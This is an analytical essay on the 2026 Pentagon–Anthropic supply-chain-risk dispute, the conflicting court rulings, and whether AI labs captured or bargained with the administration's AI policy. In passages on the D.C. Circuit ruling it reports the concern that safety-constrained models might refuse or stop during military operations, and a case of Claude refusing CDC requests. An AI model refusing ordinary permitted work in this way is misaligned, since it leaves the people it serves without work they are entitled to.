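Michael signed the official justification, a four-page memo, on March 2, one business day after Hegseth's post. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military was using Claude during active operations. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

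Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The California ruling

Hegseth had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Judge Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, 2026.

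Lin's case concerned Trump's order, Hegseth's post and a designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law Congress passed to protect military computer systems. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary could sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it, or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that this definition covers secret attacks, such as hidden malicious code, but not a supplier's open refusal to accept a contract term.

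The most important part of the ruling concerned free speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show three things:

- The First Amendment protected what it had said.
- The punishment was severe enough to discourage an ordinary person from speaking.
- The speech was a substantial reason for the punishment.

The government could still have won by proving that it would have made the same designation if Anthropic had refused quietly. It argued that it would have, but Lin disagreed. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years while praising its work, and nobody there had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

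The timing is weaker evidence than Lin suggested, because Anthropic refused the clause and publicly explained its refusal at the same time. Michael's memo is stronger evidence, because he wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth's post about the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" is similar evidence.

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. Officials had not given the company their reasons or a chance to answer before acting, and they could not show that the matter was too urgent to wait. They had also broken the rules for making a designation. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The law requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures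 and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Hegseth's six letters to congressional committees contained no such explanation.

By then the government had little technical case left against Anthropic. The company had submitted unrebutted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. Each new version was a separate model that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested before use. In a declaration on March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he filed another that discussed only the risk of future updates.

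The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to forbid contractors from doing business with Anthropic. It argued that nobody should have taken his words literally. Lin replied that the order was final on its face and that Hegseth had still not withdrawn it.

Anthropic did not win everything. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and found that five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, had not taken final action under Trump's order. She also left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means.

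### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The second case concerned Hegseth's other designation, which he made under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing (41 U.S.C. § 4713). Challenges under that law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, according to the law firm Jones Walker. In April, while the United States was fighting Iran, a panel of three judges refused to suspend this designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

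On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit panel upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude presented a national security risk covered by the 2018 law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the reasons: Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users wanted, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an ongoing operation overseas.

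Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. This is a better argument than Michael's original one. Anthropic can't switch off an installed model, but a model it has trained to refuse might do so in the middle of an operation. That could be dangerous even if everyone at Anthropic wanted the operation to succeed.

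The evidence for this risk is weaker. In the California case, the government repeatedly cited an incident in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, not Claude Gov, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Pentagon testers could also check a model for dangerous refusals before installing it, though they probably could not find all of them.

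On free speech, the majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favored more AI regulation. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

At the hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). In her dissent, she wrote that the 2018 law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026)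 similarly criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

The decision alarmed companies that weren't especially fond of Anthropic. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) had opposed the California AI law that Anthropic endorsed. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argued that the ruling widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors uncertain. Fifteen groups of outsiders had filed briefs for Anthropic, and one person, Thayer, had filed for the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired military officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, and Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan. The briefs show that the fear of arbitrary punishment extended well beyond Anthropic and its usual allies, though they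 don't show who is right about the law.

### How both rulings can stand

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| What the court reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation | The § 4713 designation |
| Does an open refusal count as a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes, on these facts |
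| Why did the government act? | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | The government can't enforce the measures | The Pentagon can exclude Claude |

The rulings can both stand because they concern different designations under different laws. The appeals court in Washington does not bind a trial judge in California, whose rulings are appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them, but the government cannot enforce Trump's order to the other agencies or Hegseth's wider ban on business with Anthropic.

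The two laws explain only part of the disagreement. Both courts had to decide why Hegseth acted, and they reached different conclusions about the same week's events. The main question is whether refusing a contract term counts as speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that punishing a company for refusing to take part in something is not automatically punishing it for speech, even if the refusal is a matter of conscience. But Trump and Hegseth also attacked what Anthropic was saying, which the article treats as close to an admission that they were punishing it for speech.

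Lin's view of the motive seems more convincing for Trump's order and the ban on contractors, because a buyer worried only about unreliable software would have no reason to stop its suppliers from using it in unrelated work. The majority's view is more plausible for the narrower act of removing Claude from military systems, which may have been reasonable even if the other measures were vindictive.

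Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive branch. Three cases is a small sample, and full appeals courts deny most rehearing requests, but Henderson's dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling help Anthropic's chances.

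### A divided administration

The administration never fully agreed on whether Anthropic was a danger. On April 7, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced that it would provide a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it. According to press reports cited in Lin's ruling, the White House budget office was preparing to let agencies use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

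By then, Lin's temporary order had suspended some of the measures against Anthropic, so agencies could lawfully work with the company but did not have to. Officials would hardly have installed Anthropic's newest model to protect their networks if they had truly feared sabotage by the company.

In early June the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's request to reconsider the designation, MLex reported. At the start of September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic." He added that the company had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side". But the next day Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and its contractors. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, attributed part of the earlier hostility to personality differences and noted that Anthropic had given its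 co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in dealing with the White House.

Lutnick's remark is the best evidence that Anthropic gave way on something, although Curi's article does not specify what the administration had asked for. Changing the person who talks to the White House is a real but small concession. It may also have been simple good sense, since any company would avoid sending someone its customer dislikes.

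### Did the government get compliance?

The government did not get the clause it demanded. Anthropic refused it when the secretary of defense directly threatened the company, kept refusing after the president carried out the threat, and was still fighting the designation in November 2026. The Pentagon did remove a supplier whose terms it disliked, but Amodei had offered to leave peacefully.

The dispute also showed that much of the government's power over Anthropic depended on measures it had no right to take. Losing its Pentagon award would have cost the company at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic put the cost of the full punishment at several billion dollars in 2026 alone, mainly because other customers might leave. The most frightening measure was the ban on contractors, which the government's lawyers could not defend. In the California case, they also accepted that a contractor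 could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

Supporters of the state direction theory could reply that courts took six months to reach a final ruling, and that most companies could not have survived the wait. Lin's temporary order came after four weeks, and by then one Anthropic partner had already moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to a competitor's model. A startup that earned half its revenue from defense contractors might have signed within a day. Anthropic could refuse because it was rich, sold mostly to private businesses and had excellent lawyers. The other frontier labs, except perhaps xAI, have similar advantages, but most smaller AI companies do not.

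The punishment may also have deterred other companies. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people who work on AI at major companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate. Such deterrence would be hard to detect, because a lab that decides not to ask for a limit leaves no record of having wanted one. The D.C. Circuit ruling makes the threat more credible for any lab that sells to the military. A lab that insists on its own rules now risks losing its contract and having the Pentagon bar other contractors from using its models in military work.

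Anthropic said that the designation had cost it billions of dollars and damaged its reputation before its stock market listing, Reuters reported. But in the record before Lin, the billions were only a forecast of losses if the measures took full effect. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen, and Lin attributed the company's resilience to her temporary order.

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026, a month after it lost in Washington. Fortune described a structure in which a company owned by the founders will hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, and a trust will elect most of the board. A president who bought 10 percent of Anthropic, as Trump did with Intel, would gain very little influence over it.

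## Had the labs captured the administration's AI policy?

Anthropic's troubles with the Pentagon count against the claim that the AI industry controlled the government, though many critics still make it. The administration's leading AI advisers came from the technology business, and the AI Action Plan contained much of what AI companies wanted. But officials can also agree with an industry for their own reasons, and scholars have argued for decades about how to distinguish such agreement from capture.

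### What would prove capture

The idea of capture goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

In the classic theory of regulatory capture, established companies want strict rules because they keep competitors out. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies this theory to AI and warns that the largest technology companies will shape any new law meant to restrain them. Sacks made much the same accusation against Anthropic. But an industry can also capture policy by weakening the rules that protect the public. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) calls this "corrosive" capture, and it is the kind most critics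 of the Trump administration have in mind.

Carpenter and Moss say capture has occurred when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. They think anyone who alleges it should do three things:

- Give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for evidence to prove it wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
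- Show that the industry deliberately pushed for the move, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Showing that a policy benefits an industry is therefore not enough to show capture. Carpenter and Moss compare a careless accusation of capture to convicting a son of his father's murder because neighbors heard the two arguing a few days earlier. The quarrel is a good reason to investigate the son, but someone else may have killed the father.

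Capture also comes in degrees. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the policy or replaced it completely. Under weak capture, the policy still does some good, but less than it should. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and far fewer are strongly captured. If they are right, finding some undue influence on AI policy would be unsurprising, and the important question is how much damage it did.

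The hardest part of the test is defining the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested looking at the laws that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works badly for AI because Congress had passed no general AI law by 2025. The administration's stated aims are a second-best standard. They are on the record, but using them would leave out any capture that happened before officials announced them.

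### How companies influence AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the most careful study of the subject, predates Trump's return to office. It draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staffers, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people from advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation in the United States and Europe. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

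They showed the experts a list of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Six came up most often:

| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, privately or at dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund researchers or control the computing power they need | 10 |
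| Information management | Companies withhold facts about their models or publicize only the flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies shape press coverage, which then influences officials | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hurt competitors. One economist said regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars. But a former congressional staffer said a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because its competitors will then have to spend money to catch up. Sacks later alleged something close to this about Anthropic.

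The experts also disagreed about what AI regulation is for. They named 14 goals, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews. This disagreement makes it hard to say when a policy has moved away from the public interest.

Wei and colleagues interviewed a small group of experts that included no one from the labs, and they finished a year before Trump took office. Their interviews can't establish whether the labs captured the administration, but they do suggest which channels of influence to examine. They also suggest that money, the channel that attracts the most attention, may not be the most important, since only four experts thought donations and gifts were an important influence on AI policy at the time.

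### Lobbying and donations

Companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. The table below gives the 2025 figures in millions of dollars, from Axios (2025) and two later Axios articles, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Google's first-quarter figure covers all of Alphabet, its parent company, and is an estimate based on numbers in Fortune (2026).

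| Company | Jan.–March | April–June | July–Sept. | Oct.–Dec. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 8.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| Google | About 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| OpenAI | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Anthropic | 0.36 | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| Nvidia | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

OpenAI's nonprofit parent spent another $150,000 in the second quarter. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives somewhat higher figures for Anthropic in the second half of the year, perhaps because it includes outside lobbying firms. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* lists $720,000 for Musk's social network X in 2025 but has no separate figure for xAI.

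These sums cover every subject a company lobbied on. Meta and Google also lobbied about children's online safety, advertising and trade, so most of their spending may have had little to do with AI. The figures for AI lobbying alone are large but rough. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI that year, or about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. It counted a lobbyist who reported AI work once the same as one who worked on nothing else.

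The biggest spenders on lobbying did not consistently do best, as they should have if lobbying money had bought policy. Meta spent more than any other technology company in 2025. The AI Action Plan endorsed open models, as Meta had asked, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium Meta wanted on state AI laws. In January 2026 the Federal Trade Commission said it would appeal Meta's court victory in the monopoly case over Instagram and WhatsApp. Nvidia spent less than Anthropic in the second quarter of 2025, but two weeks into the next quarter it won back permission to sell the H20 in China, despite Anthropic's opposition to those sales.

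The amounts were also tiny compared with what was at stake. OpenAI spent about $3 million on lobbying in a year when its computing commitments reached $1.4 trillion. If lobbying reliably bought policy at that price, we would expect OpenAI to have spent much more on lobbying.

A company may also lobby more because it is losing. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk that quarter. It spent $1.97 million the next quarter, more than Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

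Some of the best evidence against capture also comes from the second quarter. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, whose models went offline while the company rushed to negotiate, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The government also delayed the rollout of OpenAI's latest model, in a quarter when OpenAI spent a record $1.2 million on lobbying. An industry that controlled its regulator would not normally have to bargain with it to restore its products. Lobbying by AI companies jumped again in the third quarter as the prospect of regulation grew, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta still spent the most among the large technology companies, at $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

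Google and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes these gifts as campaign money, but federal law bars companies from giving to presidential candidates. The same paper puts Elon Musk's spending on pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election at $250 million. Musk got a White House office, but on the second day of the term Trump promoted a project for OpenAI, the competitor Musk was suing.

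Since then the industry has put much more money into elections for other offices. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped create a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Birhane and colleagues write that its backers pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. Meta set aside $65 million to elect sympathetic state officials in 2026, according to a New York Times report cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

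This money can affect politicians who never receive any of it. A senator may drop an AI bill because a super PAC could pay for a challenger's advertisements. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials had taken Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 promise to fund candidates as a warning against any AI regulation. But election spending mostly puts pressure on legislators, and the administration made most of the AI policy of 2025 without them. The companies also spent money to defeat each other's preferred policies, which would make little sense if they had jointly captured the government.

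### Officials from the industry

The White House had hired some technology investors, so it did not need lobbyists to learn what investors thought. Sacks and Krishnan came from venture capital. Kratsios had worked at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, between his two periods in the White House.

In early 2024, none of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry, as some scholars think financial regulators identified with Wall Street before the 2008 crisis. It would be harder to say that officials in the second Trump administration don't identify with the industry. Someone who has spent their career funding technology companies will probably notice the costs of a new rule sooner than its benefits, even if no company asks them to. Still, none of the three came to the White House directly from a frontier lab.

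Sacks's investments have attracted the most criticism. He sold some prominent holdings, including Amazon, Meta and xAI. But according to Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, filings show that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in AI-related technology companies that would benefit from a moratorium on state AI laws. Sacks has denied having a conflict of interest.

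The figure of 400 may be less serious than it sounds, since nearly every new software company could call itself AI-related by 2025. The sales also removed his stakes in two of the five frontier labs. His remaining holdings gave him a financial reason to want light regulation of startups but little reason to favor the labs, because startups buy the labs' models and gain when labs have to compete on price. When Sarah Friar suggested a federal backstop for OpenAI's chips, Sacks answered that if one lab failed, others would take its place.

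None of this makes the arrangement a good one. Governments restrict officials' investments because outsiders can't know an official's motives. Sacks may sincerely believe that state AI laws hurt startups, as he has long said, but he also helped write an order against those laws while his firm owned companies that might profit from it.

### Podcasts and the race with China

The Associated Press published *From tech podcasts to policy* (2025) when the AI Action Plan came out, and its headline described the plan as leaning heavily on Silicon Valley's ideas. The podcast most closely connected with the plan was *All-In*, which Sacks hosts with three other technology investors. It also helped host the event where Trump presented the plan.

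The overlap is real, but it is weak evidence of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because their definition requires an industry to move policy and these officials had not changed their minds. *All-In* had discussed regulatory capture in AI by 2023, and the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order. A president who appoints people already opposed to regulation gets less of it, whether or not any company asks. Critics can reply that wealthy donors and investors helped shape Trump's platform and choice of advisers. This may be true, but it would be capture of a campaign, which is harder to distinguish from ordinary politics.

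Wei and colleagues also wrote that companies sometimes accuse others of capture when the accusation serves their own interests, and they gave Andreessen Horowitz as one example.

Another idea has spread well beyond the podcast's hosts. AI companies regularly tell policymakers that regulation would cost America its race with China, according to the same interviews. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", meaning that a country gives up safety rules in the hope of winning. He thinks this makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

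- A lead in AI lasts long enough to be useful.
- Regulation slows companies down a lot.
- A faster country without rules is safer than a slower one with them.

Abiri rejects all three. For example, he cites data in which the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. He argues that a country should not permanently give up safety rules for a lead that can disappear that quickly. He thinks the idea persists because it suits companies that want freedom and politicians who want a simple story.

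But Abiri's numbers could also support urgency, since an official who sees a competitor catching up may reasonably decide to move faster. More importantly, even if Abiri is right that the policy is a mistake, officials can make mistakes without an industry leading them into it. Many were worried about China for reasons unrelated to AI companies.

Citing the rivalry with China plainly helps companies that want to avoid regulation, but people also cite it to argue for more control. Anthropic did so when it asked for tighter controls on chip exports and more federal testing, and Republican committee chairmen did so against Nvidia.

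### The critics' case and the reply

Alix Fraser of Issue One said the administration was "packed with tech industry insiders" who had acted for their own companies and "not the American people". A coalition of labor, consumer and environmental groups said the administration's AI Action Plan was "written by Big Tech interests" and published its own "People's AI Action Plan" in response.

Birhane and colleagues made the fullest academic case. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, political donations and friendly research, then found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The arguments that most often accompanied these were that regulation stifles innovation, that red tape is excessive, and that the national interest is at stake. They concluded that policymakers should treat the combined power of AI companies and governments as an emergency.

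The study is more useful as a catalog of tactics than as proof that they worked. It counts what journalists reported, and some of its categories, such as breaking copyright or privacy law, are misconduct but not capture. The researchers write that they did not try to measure the extent of capture. One of them, Zeerak Talat, told Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine, that they could not draw a causal link between companies' attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power.

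Critics also tend to exaggerate what the industry won. Trump's December 2025 order told federal agencies to put pressure on the states, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later. Issue One wrongly wrote that the order "imposed a moratorium on AI regulation", which would have made the capture argument much stronger.

*Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University student paper by Dinesh, has better evidence because it concerns a specific request. Under the Clean Water Act, a developer needs a federal permit to fill in wetlands. A nationwide permit approves a whole type of project in advance, which saves developers a long individual review. Meta suggested a nationwide permit for data centers in a letter, and the AI Action Plan recommended exploring one. Officials who were generally enthusiastic about data centers would not necessarily have chosen that tool, so Meta's letter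 may well have made a difference.

Influence over a detail does not yet amount to capture. Congress allows nationwide permits only for activities that do minimal environmental harm. If officials respect that limit, the change Meta asked for will just reduce paperwork. But if they use the permit to approve projects that destroy large wetlands, critics will be able to cite both the legal limit and Meta's request, which is most of the evidence Carpenter and Moss require to show capture.

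Dinesh goes too far in arguing that, because the law requires agencies to consider public comments, similarities between the plan and the companies' letters can't be a coincidence. That duty applies when agencies write binding rules, and the plan contained only recommendations. Agencies also don't always follow the comments they consider. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

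Tran and colleagues also examined 2,664 comments on AI policy to see whether companies were giving officials so much technical information that nobody else could match it. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies control what officials know. However, they measured only submitted comments, and companies can also persuade officials in meetings.

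The administration's defenders have three main replies to the charge of capture, and they are not equally good.

Their best reply is that officials already held these views. Trump and Vance had announced much of their program before OSTP received the labs' letters. Ball (2025), the plan's main drafter, had published his own ideas in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He opposed a central AI regulator but did not want to leave the labs alone. He proposed letting labs volunteer for oversight by private bodies in return for protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Google had told the White House that developers should not be responsible for such misuse. Ball and Google both favored some legal protection for developers, but the plan did not offer it.

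The second reply is that the labs disagreed among themselves. They disagreed on open models, chips and disclosure, so no policy could have pleased them all. But one company can capture a policy while its competitors complain, and Carpenter and Moss allow for this by including cases in which only part of an industry applies the pressure.

Finally, the labs lost on important requests. The plan fully met four of the 11 requests compared earlier, and Congress refused the preemption that OpenAI, Google and Meta all wanted. The plan also included measures that safety advocates liked, such as research into how models work and a way of checking where exported chips end up. Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* quoted Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called the plan "cautiously promising", and Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, who called it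 a "missed opportunity" to discuss losing control of AI. These results are hard to reconcile with strong capture but compatible with weak capture, since an industry can lose many arguments and still get more than it should.

Copyright may be the most plausible case of weak capture by the labs. The administration eventually gave OpenAI the court intervention it had requested, over the objections of the Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright. The case for capture is reasonable but incomplete, because whether the public lost depends on how you weigh cheaper AI against writers' and artists' income, and because Trump had publicly sided with the companies as early as July 2025.

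### Nvidia and the investors

Nvidia comes closer than any frontier lab to meeting all three parts of the test for capture. In Paris, Vance had promised to keep American chips from adversaries, so the administration had itself stated the public interest at stake. Policy moved away from that interest when Commerce opened the way to H200 sales, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. The company's lobbying spending had risen from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.95 million in 2025.

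The trade talks with Xi, the government's share of the price, or the argument for keeping China dependent on American chips could have led to the same decision without Huang, though his access to Trump surely helped.

Venture capital firms are the other strong candidates for having captured the policy. Andreessen Horowitz spent $2.7 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, more than either OpenAI or Anthropic, though some of that lobbying concerned cryptocurrency and taxes. One of its partners became a senior White House adviser, and another investor, Sacks, led the campaign against state AI laws. If an industry can capture a government by supplying its officials, investors came closer than the labs did.

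Yet the investors' campaign had achieved relatively little by the end of November 2026, producing neither a preemption law nor a court victory. The investors' interests also overlap with the labs', since venture firms own shares in some of the labs, so it is difficult to say whose victory a given policy would be.

Nvidia's success was more substantial but did not last either, as the controls of November 2026 showed. Other parts of the government wrote those controls after Commerce had been slow to act, which suggests that the problem lay more with one department than with the whole administration. Even Commerce may only have been trying to avoid a fight with China.

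## Was it a bargain, and could either side enforce it?

The remaining explanation is that the labs and the administration traded. A trade usually leaves clearer evidence than capture does, because each side gives something up only if it gets something in return. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed such a trade in writing.

### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan was mostly a list of requests, but its section on state laws offered something in return. Lehane proposed that the government receive "learnings and access, where appropriate, in exchange for providing the private sector relief" from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures. Companies would keep officials informed about their models' risks and capabilities, and the government could set up testing on its own secure premises. A company that took part would get:

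- protection from some lawsuits and from state rules on frontier model security;
- easier routes to government contracts, including national security work;
- classified intelligence about threats from hackers and foreign spies;
- confidentiality for the information it shared.

Lehane said in an interview that part of the incentive "ought to be that you don't have to go through the state stuff", according to Insurance Journal.

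OpenAI's proposal was better designed as an exchange than the moratorium Congress considered a few months later. Only participating companies would have been protected from state AI laws, so a lab that stopped cooperating would presumably have faced those laws again. The moratorium would have freed every company from them without requiring access to its models in return, so Congress never voted on the exchange OpenAI had proposed.

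The offer had a serious flaw because, as Lehane admitted in a footnote, overriding state laws "will require an act of Congress". The Commerce Department could accept the access, but it could not grant the most valuable part of the relief. A lab that gave access to its models first would have been relying on Congress, which had not agreed to anything.

### The testers and their agreements

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center would be "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government", close to the "single, efficient 'front door'" that OpenAI had wanted. It would sign voluntary testing agreements with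 developers and, as OpenAI had also suggested, resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvão (2025), one of the Harvard researchers who analyzed the comments on the AI Action Plan, saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and competition. MacKenzie's reading fits the center's later work better, because the testing continued and grew, though Carvão described the administration's language accurately.

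MeriTalk noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements in August 2024, under President Biden. OpenAI had thus agreed to provide access without any relief from state laws seven months before Lehane proposed trading access for relief. This weakens the case that OpenAI's offer led to a bargain. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

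Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that it could test what the models were able to do. If an ordinary model refuses to help plan a cyberattack, the tester can't tell whether it could help without its safeguards. Providing these versions was a real concession, because they would be more dangerous than ordinary models if someone stole them.

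The promised relief had not arrived by June 2026, when the law firm Pillsbury noted that states were still passing laws on frontier models and that Congress had only a discussion draft on preemption. xAI came closest to getting what Lehane had described. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, and the state replaced the disputed law nine days after CAISI announced the company's testing agreement. But no public evidence connects the two events, and Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed to testing without similar help.

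Contracts did not depend on testing either. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave equal awards to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had testing agreements, and to Google and xAI, which had not announced any. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, even though it was one of the two labs that had cooperated with the testers longest.

The labs had other reasons to let the government test their models, including the government's knowledge of weapons. They may also have hoped that cooperating would eventually persuade Congress to help them. If so, they were building goodwill that nobody was obliged to repay.

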